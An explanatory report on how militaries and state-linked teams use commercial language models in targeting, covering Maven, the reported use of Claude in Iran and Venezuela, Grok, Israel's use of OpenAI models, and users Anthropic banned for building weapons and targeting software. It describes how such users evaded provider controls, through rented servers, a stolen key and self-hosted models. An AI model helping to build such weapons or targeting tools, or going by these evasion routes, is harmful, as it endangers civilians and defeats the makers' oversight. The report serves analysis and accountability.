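# The Use of Commercial AI Models by Armed Forces and Armed Groups in Targeting and Military Operations

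## What does it mean to use a commercial AI model in targeting?

A commercial language model is a general-purpose AI model that a company sells or releases to the public or to businesses. It reads and writes text, and often images and code. The best-known American ones are Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). People mostly use them for office work, programming and conversation, but armed forces use them too. According to press reports, the US military ran Claude on its secret networks to help choose targets in Iran. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes teams in China, Russia and Yemen that broke the company's rules by using Claude to write software for weapons.

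The phrase "using AI in targeting" is loose enough to cover both a staff officer who has a model condense forty pages of intelligence reports and an engineer whose drone picks out a person and detonates without anyone deciding that it should. The two cases differ in almost every way that matters, including who could have intervened.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a target to checking the result of a strike: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call it the kill chain, though *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference page from The Lightning Press, applies it equally to nonlethal effects such as information operations. Dynamic targeting is the American doctrinal term for this fast work. It takes place within a slower planning cycle, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides into six phases, from the commander's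 objectives through target development and the choice of forces to assessment. Both cycles generate a lot of text, which language models can process.

Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, hidden somewhere in a province.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) uses *find* to mean identifying something as a target of interest and learning enough to know what it is and why it matters. To find the launcher, an analyst could have a model read intercepted messages, informants' reports and repair records, and list every mention of the launcher's unit. If the target is a person, the task is to match identities. Anthropic's testers gave models simulated posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook and asked which accounts belonged to the same person, and whether that person was a target, a close associate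 or part of the background.

To *fix* the launcher is to determine where it is at a given time. A model could use the buildings and vegetation in a photograph that a crew member posted to work out where he took it, or guess a person's home town from slang and local references. Even a correct guess at the town is much less precise than the coordinates needed to bomb the launcher. Anthropic's own tests deal mainly with locating people in large urban areas for further surveillance, and the company leaves near-real-time location on a battlefield to future research.

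*Tracking* is mostly done by sensors and by software that follows objects in video. The language model then processes that software's output. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeats his remark from her book. In the example, the pattern might be that the truck leaves a certain shed before dawn every third day.

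In the fourth step, also called *target*, someone must decide whether to strike, with what, and ahead of which other targets. A model could rank the list, match weapons to targets, or draft courses of action, which are worked-out options for the commander to choose from. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists drafting and ranking these options among the tasks that AI-enabled tools perform or assist, along with estimating collateral damage. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) adds that the Pentagon reportedly even uses AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. The research literature is more tentative about language models in particular. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) says they have "potential" for drafting options quickly, and *On the Military Applications of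 Large Language Models* (2025) describes mainly prospective uses.

Large language models have the smallest role in *engagement*. Software that steers a drone through its last few hundred metres must correct the course many times a second, and a model running in a distant data centre responds too slowly to do this. But the model may have written the steering software months earlier. That work falls outside the targeting cycle and would not appear in any record of the strike.

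The last step is *assessment*, which means judging whether the strike worked and whether another is needed. A model could compare images from before and after, read the pilots' reports and draft a damage summary. The assessment guides the next search for targets. If a pilot writes "probably destroyed" and the model shortens it to "destroyed" in the summary, the launcher drops off the target list even though it may have survived.

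### Four kinds of system

Computer vision, the oldest of the AI tools in this work, labels objects in images. CSIS describes a yellow box appearing around a possible target in live drone or satellite video on an operator's screen. Engineers train vision systems for that narrow task, and they cannot draft a plan or answer a question. People often cite figures about these systems in arguments about chatbots. The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures measure object recognition, not how often Claude or ChatGPT makes errors when summarising a report.

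Language models have much broader training, on web pages, books and code. Policy writers often use the wider term "foundation model", which also covers general-purpose image and sound generators. Current language models accept pictures as well as text, so they overlap more with computer vision than they used to. But a general model analyzing a holiday photograph is still a different tool from a detector scanning hours of drone footage for trucks, and they fail in different ways.

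A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. It usually combines several kinds of AI with a good deal of ordinary software. The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that vision software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank those weapons. As described, that algorithm need not be a language model, and CSIS places the language models in a separate Palantir layer that answers questions and analyses documents. So a report that the military "used Maven" for a strike, even with Claude installed in it, does not establish whether Claude was used on that target.

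The Gospel and Lavender systems that Israel has used in Gaza are the standard example of AI targeting in news reports, but they are not foundation models, as *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out. The paper cites them as a precedent for the harm that error-prone predictions can do to civilians, which is a fair use of the case, but they are not evidence about commercial chatbots.

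Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. US policy does not ban such weapons. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon's directive has senior officials review whether a design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and broader human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may satisfy that standard.

In practice, the line between decision support and autonomy depends on how closely a person reviews the system's recommendations. If an officer approves them faster than he can read them, the system is decision support in little more than name. A language model can also run inside a weapon. According to Anthropic, a Russia-based team used Claude to write software for a drone swarm in which a second, much smaller language model would run on board and control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned.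 The team designed it to choose targets, including people, and to issue the command to detonate with no human involved. Anthropic saw the team test the software in simulation and load code onto real circuit boards.

### How an armed actor gets hold of a model

A user's route to the model largely determines what its maker can know. The table gives the usual position; contracts can change it.

| Route | What the maker can see | What the maker can switch off |
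|---|---|---|
| Consumer account: the public website or app | Conversations, uploaded files, sign-up and connection data | Single requests, or the whole account |
| Developer interface: the customer's own software sends requests to the maker's servers | Requests and answers, filed under the paying customer's access key | Single requests, or the key |
| Cloud reseller: another company offers the model inside its own service | Whatever the reseller passes on, which may not include the end user's identity | Supply to the reseller, who controls the end user's access |
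| Classified deployment: the model runs on a government's secret networks | Little or nothing, unless the contract gives the maker a place inside | Disputed, and dependent on the contract |
| Open-weight download: the user runs the model's files on his own machines | Nothing | Nothing |

On the first two routes, the maker can run safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block or flag those that look harmful. It can also review an account's history. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team and found that eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. But account records may not show who is using an account or where they are. The drone team hid its location behind rented servers, and in an unrelated criminal case, an extortionist used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the key was in a victim's name.

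Resellers put distance between a model's maker and its users. Palantir's commercial customers can pick from a catalogue of models by different makers, but they deal with Palantir. Routes to a model can also be combined. Claude reached Maven's users through Palantir's software, over classified networks, on a platform that RUSI says Amazon's cloud business hosts. Two companies and official secrecy therefore separated Anthropic from the officers using its model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know.

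After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the courts had to consider how much control a company keeps over its model on a classified network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on those networks, Newsday reported in April 2026. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Katsas was willing to set aside the concern about a real-time "kill switch" but pressed the concern that the model is unpredictable. The court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Even a company that cannot reach the installed copy of its model can influence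 what the customer gets by training the next version.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It states that its models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates its own classifiers there, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. "Classified deployment" can therefore mean that the maker sees nothing of how its model is used, that it filters every request, or something in between. Outsiders can check very little of this, because the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract was released fully redacted.

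Users of open-weight models do not need to negotiate with the developer. One China-based researcher whom Anthropic banned had been running a self-hosted model alongside Claude and had connected his targeting software to the self-hosted model. The ban ended his access to Claude but could not stop him from using the model on his own network.

### Authorised and prohibited use

Authorised use is military use that the maker or reseller has agreed to by contract or permits in its terms. Prohibited use breaks the maker's usage policy (its published rules on what customers may do), its rules on who may have access, or both. For example, Anthropic closed the account of a China-based actor who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, because its policy forbids weapons development and it does not offer Claude in China.

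Whether a use is authorised or prohibited depends on more than the task. An American command may be authorised to use a model to rank enemy air-defence sites, but the same work is prohibited for the researcher with the self-hosted model, who used Claude to build software that does it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when asked to prioritise airstrike targets. Its maker, OpenAI, nevertheless sells to the Pentagon for "all lawful purposes".

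The two words also don't correspond to legal and illegal. An authorised strike can violate the laws of war, and a Chinese military researcher who breaks Anthropic's policy may not be breaking Chinese law. The line between the two also moves when companies change their policies. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use outright. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over where to draw the line. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

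### Kinds of evidence

Contracts show what the parties planned and permitted, but they can't show that a model helped choose a particular target. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The agreements commit the companies to building prototypes for purposes that include "warfighting". Even the wording of a contract can be uncertain. One released document included a request for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the text was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase.

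Officials' on-the-record statements are good evidence for facts within their job. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. A BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), is consistent with this. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but that remark deserves less weight because his department was in court against Anthropic at the time.

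Statements from anonymous officials are harder to use as evidence but sometimes more candid. One official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what he measured and what he compared it with. Another told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours of work on government systems, which an official would not readily say if named.

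Companies' account records come closest to direct observation because they contain what the user typed and what the model answered. They don't show what the user does offline unless the user mentions it. Anthropic knows that a weapons team in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, and that the test apparently failed, because the team came back within hours to ask Claude why. If the rocket had flown well, the team might not have sent such a message. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it describes them as notable rather than typical. Outsiders cannot check its assessments of who was behind an account.

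Interviews with former fighters cover AI use that no company log records, such as when members of a non-state armed group (an organised force outside any recognised state's military) share a phone or run a downloaded model. They can show how the group got access and what its members thought the tool was good for. But memories fade, and a detainee may have reasons to please the interviewer. If a former fighter says his unit asked a chatbot about drones, the answer has usually been lost, so researchers cannot tell whether it gave the unit anything that a video on the subject would not have.

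## Which armed forces have used these models with the makers' agreement?

The United States has used these models most extensively, and its use is the best documented. In 2025 the Pentagon contracted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for a total of $800 million, according to RUSI. Named Pentagon officials have since confirmed that Claude, and later Grok, ran inside the Maven Smart System. Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft during the war in Gaza. Many other armed forces use some kind of AI, but there is very little evidence about their use of language models.

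### From data feed to strike order

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video with software, because the military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast described five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. This work led to the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven", although the wider programme includes other projects, such as the vision models that feed the system.

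Maven's first function is to bring data together on a single map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, CSIS reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The sources include satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and written documents.

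Vision software then labels objects in the imagery, and an analyst confirms or corrects the labels. The user picks a target and a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. In the same speech, Stanley said Maven also generates courses of action for the strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

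Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the staff work involved in targeting, as Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes it. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that fly. Maven speeds up some of these steps. RUSI points out that it is unclear how much checking the people involved did in Iran.

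Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolated that figure from a claim by the vendor, Palantir, that the number doubles every six months. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system that manages fires.

### Where the language model sits

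Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) is the layer that connects Maven to language models. CSIS describes three of the tools, based on unpublished company documents. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build functions that call a language model, without writing code.

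Maven Logic is easy to overlook because it sounds like office software. A function built in Maven Logic can run without anyone typing a question. A unit could in principle build one that reads every incoming report and flags those that mention a missile battery, and the officers who saw the flags might not think they were using a chatbot.

In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an operator who has confirmed the presence of an enemy tank asks an AI assistant for three ways of dealing with it. The assistant suggests a fighter jet, long-range artillery, or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. The commander approves the infantry, and the system writes a battle plan with a route to the tank. The scenario was invented and illustrated features that Palantir still planned to build. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described a similar process with live inputs, in which an AIP agent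 received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

To answer a request like the one about the tank, a language model needs facts from Maven's databases and the vision software, such as where the tank is and which units are nearby. The model interprets the question, retrieves the right data and writes an answer, which may include a judgement about which option is best. The answer appears as one block of text, so an officer reading it cannot easily tell the retrieved facts from the judgement.

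Some uses are routine. One Maven feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, and includes a policy library that runs on a language model. This work is notoriously slow. CSIS also raises the possibility that engineers used Anthropic's coding tools on Maven's own software, though neither the government nor its contractors have said whether they did.

Claude reached classified networks in late 2024. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on them, and Palantir announced that November that it would offer Claude there through AIP. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on and that Maven could work without it. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model, and AIP gave users access to other models before Claude arrived.

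The most quoted measure of Maven's value comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The comparison comes from a Georgetown University study, and *Beyond Targeting*, by two researchers at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), repeats it. The result is striking, though an exercise is a less demanding test than a war. It is not evidence about Claude, which joined Maven only when those exercises were ending or over.

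Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, has given a more modest figure. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which draws on The Economist, he said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. The most likely explanation for the gap between the two figures is that a tenth refers to planning a whole operation and a hundredth to a single targeting cell, but people who cite either figure rarely say which task they mean.

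### Venezuela, January 2026

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026 in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. Venezuela's defence ministry counted 83 dead, according to a press report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The press first connected the raid with Claude in February, the month CSIS gives for the raid itself.

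The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. They did not explain what Claude did, which could have ranged from helping to plan the assault to summarising documents for someone only indirectly involved. Anthropic's spokesman would not comment on any specific operation but said that every use of Claude had to comply with the company's usage policies. The Defense Department declined to comment.

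Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, came closer to confirming it. Fortune (2026) reports his account of the raid's aftermath, which he gave on the All-In podcast in March. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its AI had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off their access. Michael said he had worried that the software might go down or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one", and had raised this with the defence secretary. His alarm makes little sense unless the military already relied on Claude for operations of this kind, but he did not say what Claude had done in the raid.

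Later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) treats the Journal's story as confirmation that the Pentagon accessed Claude through Palantir in Venezuela. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* goes further, stating as "Fact", without giving a source, that the military used Claude in "the targeting and capture" of Maduro. The Washington Post's sources repeated in March that Claude had been part of the raid, which supports the Journal's story unless the same people had talked to both papers.

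### Iran, from 28 February 2026

The Iran campaign is the first major war in which a military is reported to have used a commercial language model for targeting. It began on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days the Journal reported that Central Command was using Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). These phrases do not establish exactly how Claude was used, since "target identification" could mean naming a new target or looking up an old one.

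The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* gives the fullest account. Two people familiar with the system told the paper that, during planning for a possible strike, "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One of them said that the pairing had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, and that the AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Many other articles repeat these details, including one in Responsible Statecraft that credits the Post for the targets, coordinates and ranking. This repetition doesn't strengthen the claim, because it still rests on two anonymous people.

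Named officials have confirmed less. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports Stanley as saying on 17 March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations. Stanley, a senior official, thus acknowledged that Claude was part of the campaign, though only in a reporter's paraphrase. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds, and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Neither man said publicly that Claude had suggested or ranked a target.

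Use of Claude in Maven also varied between services. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps, citing the department's new guidance, said in an interview on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

#### The strike counts

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command put the total at 5,500 targets by 11 March. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, a third of the first day's pace.

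The first day's count of 1,000 targets is a poor measure of how fast the software finds them. By Joshi's account, an intelligence directorate builds its database of possible targets well ahead of any orders to attack, so many of the 1,000 must have been on file before the attack began. The Post's sources place Claude's suggestions in that planning stage. The count does show that American staffs could match, schedule and order a thousand strikes in a day, but Maven's older parts do most of that work. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells Maven, said that people would look back on Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

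#### Did Claude choose targets?

Accounts of Claude's role in targeting conflict. A source close to Anthropic contradicted the Post's two sources, telling Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Defense One, relying on Joshi, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets but acts as a kind of sophisticated interface that helps the other modules and AI models work together. Scientific American says that it summarises information. Klare, by contrast, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists by type of target, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists within minutes of a damage report, but he names no source for this.

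These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. For example, a planner might type, "List the air-defence radars within range of the northern route, most important first." Claude would turn the request into a database search, which might return forty radars that analysts and vision software had identified months before. Claude would then rank them and write a line about each. Someone could honestly say either that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested and ranked forty targets, or that Claude had not drawn up the list, because every radar on it was already in the database. This example is consistent with a defence official's description to MIT Technology Review of how chatbots can rank lists of targets.

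The disagreement is about more than words. If Claude ranked the sites, it influenced which ones the planes hit first and perhaps which ones they never reached, because a planner with an hour to review forty candidates will look hardest at the top ten. The word "interface" understates that influence.

Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. The Post's sources were describing a tool the military wanted to keep. The source close to Anthropic was speaking just after reports that American forces had mistakenly hit a school in Minab, when critics were asking whether Claude was to blame. It is unclear how anyone at Anthropic could know how the military used its tools, since its chief executive did not know whether they had played a part in that strike. The denial may therefore describe how Palantir designed the product, or how Anthropic understood the arrangement, more than what officers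 did with it in March.

The claim that Claude was part of the targeting workflow in Iran is well supported. It is plausible that Claude ranked targets, but that claim rests on the word of two unnamed people. There is no good public evidence that it came up with targets that were not already in the military's data. The officers' requests and the answers they received could settle the matter, but those records are classified.

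### Grok and the 2,000 targets

In June 2026 many headlines credited another chatbot, xAI's Grok, with a role in the same war. The headlines arose from an air pollution lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had brought over gas turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's data centres. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a sworn statement by Stanley in support, Air Force Times reports. Stanley wrote that Grok was running in Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", and that shutting down the power plant would hold back Grok's development.

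Stanley also brought up Iran. According to Air Force Times and The Washington Times (2026), American forces used Grok to help send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. But in his sentence as quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the Maven Smart System "enabled US forces" to hit those targets within 96 hours. Stanley then called this a testament to the efficiency that "the Grok Gov Model" had made possible. His wording suggests that Grok enabled the strikes, but he did not quite say so, and he did not explain how anyone had used Grok in combat.

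The dates make it unlikely that Grok played a large role in those four days. On 19 February, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were available only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). xAI's agreement on classified use dates from 23 February, and the war began on 28 February, which left very little time to install a model on a top-secret network. Michael himself said in the spring that he couldn't simply "turn on a few other models", because integrating software into those systems takes a lot of work. On 17 March, Stanley said that the move away from Claude in the Iran operations would take more than a month to begin.

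Grok may have been running on a classified network earlier than the public record suggests, or Stanley may have meant that Grok could now deliver the efficiency Maven had shown in Iran. He made the statement to help xAI keep its power supply. It is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by mid-June, which fell within his job to know, but weak evidence about the opening days of the war.

Stanley's statement also gives a rare figure for the use of language models in Maven. Users put nearly two billion tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) a day through the platform on the top-secret network, which Stanley equated to as many as six million pages. The figure shows that officers use these models heavily, but not how much of the text concerned targets rather than other work such as logistics.

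Vincent reports that by September Maven's users had both ChatGPT and Grok, and that, according to Michael, they found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. In its filing in the Mississippi case, the government had earlier counted Grok among three models able to support operations on secret and top-secret networks, according to Gizmodo. No named official has described what ChatGPT does in Maven.

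Most American service members who use a commercial model at work use it for much more ordinary tasks, on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes the military version of ChatGPT added there as a day-to-day assistant. One official told Vincent that he refuses to see any staff product that its author has not run through AI at least once. That rule could affect military operations if the product is a briefing on an enemy's air defences, but running such a briefing through AI would not normally be described as using AI in targeting.

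### Israel

People associate AI targeting most with Israel, largely because of two systems its military built itself. Lavender scores individual people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Lavender profiled more than 37,000 people. Responsible Statecraft puts its false-positive rate at 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked if that rate held across the whole group. The Gospel, a similar system, recommends buildings and other structures for attack.

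Neither system is a language model. Lavender uses data about a person to produce a numerical score. It cannot read a question, summarise a report or explain its score, and no American company sells it to the public. Its reported failures came from a crude score and from officers who, according to press reports that The Soufan Center cites, made minimal checks before strikes. Officers who use a chatbot to rank targets can defer to its ranking just as readily.

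Israel's military has used American commercial models in its war, getting OpenAI's through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A February 2025 Associated Press investigation drew on internal documents, data, and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. It found that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The increase followed a change in OpenAI's terms, which had ruled out military use until January 2024. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which can be true when a reseller holds the contract.

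An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. A commercial product can therefore contribute to a strike without handling a target list, and any translation errors it makes may enter a home-built system like Lavender as data. An officer described one mistranslation to the AP. The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". The program used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The AP did not establish that an OpenAI model had made this mistake.

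Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, so the reviews did not cover that use. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

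An Israeli military official told the Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that Israel struck 3,400 targets in the first twelve days of the Iran war. Five people familiar with the issue said that Israel, like the United States, was using Palantir's Maven. The Post also reports, without attributing this to the five, that Claude powers part of the American version. It does not report that the Israeli version uses Claude, and that should not be assumed, because AIP can run on different makers' models.

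### NATO, Ukraine and others

NATO signed its own contract with Palantir in 2025 and has released a video presenting its version of Maven as giving commanders a video-game-like view of the battle, according to The Washington Post. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's existing users. These allies therefore have access to a platform designed to work with language models, but there is no public account of a NATO member using a named commercial model to choose or rank a target.

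Ukraine's war depends heavily on drones and software, and RUSI lists the country with Britain, China and Russia among those where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. RUSI's description covers every kind of AI, from object detectors to route planners, and does not identify a language model or the company that supplied it. Ukrainian officers may well ask a chatbot to translate an intercepted Russian message or tidy up a report. If so, they are probably using ordinary business or consumer accounts, and the maker would not recognise them as military users.

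## How have states and state-linked teams used models that were closed to them?

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but people in all three countries have used it for military work. Almost everything publicly known about how they did so comes from Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company gives each actor a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Six of the cases concern conventional weapons: three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The report places an Iranian case among its surveillance cases, though its purpose was plainly military. All of these users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not with Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

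### Handbooks on the US Navy

In the Iranian case, GTG-30005, the user had Claude help build a program that gathered public information about American naval forces in the region and compiled it into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The material included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, a list of websites that reveal naval movements, scripts for searching commercial satellite imagery, and a roster of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. The user also asked Claude to list known security flaws in shipboard systems, such as satellite terminals and industrial controls.

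Anthropic gives the user, GTG-30005, the vague label "Iran-nexus" and names no agency. In the same report, it states with high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. The GTG-30005 user was also writing software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combines number-plate readers with the interception of phone identifiers. This other work is the best clue to the user's identity, and it suggests a contractor with government clients or a developer inside a ministry. It doesn't establish that anyone in the armed forces ordered the handbooks.

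No public evidence ties an Iranian strike to them either. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) points out that Anthropic named no ships, bases or operating areas, and that much of the underlying information was already public. In August 2026 the State Department sanctioned Iran-based entities that had gathered intelligence for targeting US forces, according to the press release reproduced in *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet on today’s OFAC Iran Sanctions* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). There is no known link between those entities and the Claude account, although Anthropic had passed what it knew to government authorities.

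A handbook like this would help most with the *find* step of the targeting cycle and much less with fixing a ship's position. A carrier moving at 30 knots can be about 700 nautical miles away a day later, and warships can turn their transponders off. The program therefore probably matters more than the handbooks, since its owner can rerun it whenever the public sources change. Anthropic banned the account and built detections for similar activity, but the ban doesn't delete any code the user had already saved.

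### Air-defence software with Taiwan as the default

A user in China, GTG-17002, had Claude build software for planning the suppression of air defenses, the radars and missile batteries that an air force usually has to jam or destroy before its bombers can fly over a country. The software consisted of about 16 modules in Chinese and went through 12 versions. It takes in data on an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications nodes. It calculates the radars' range, estimates how well jamming would work, and ranks the sites by value and vulnerability. Then it assigns jamming sorties to targets over a campaign of several days. Claude worked on everything from the underlying logic to the user interface and also drafted targeting instructions.

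Partway through the project, the user changed the simulation's default scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. The targets included a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases, the headquarters of a regional combatant command, and batteries of American-made Patriot and Taiwanese Tien Kung missiles.

The default scenario loads when someone opens the program, so it is good evidence of how its author expected the software to be used. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to attack, because defence researchers everywhere simulate the war their own military is preparing for, and a demonstration for a Chinese military audience would naturally feature Taiwan. But a planner could replace the 12 sites with a current target list without rewriting the software.

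Anthropic assesses that the user was a defence and military-industrial researcher. Account data and flagged content pointed to links with Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). These links could mean that the user was an employee, a contractor or a student.

The software presumably ran, since its author took it through 12 versions, but whether it gave correct answers is unknown. Textbooks contain the basic equations for radar range and jamming, but how a particular Patriot radar behaves under jamming is secret, and a public chatbot is unlikely to have that information. A military institute might have its own measurements to enter. Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that a Chinese unit adopted the software. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but the researcher still had the finished code and the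 self-hosted model already connected to it.

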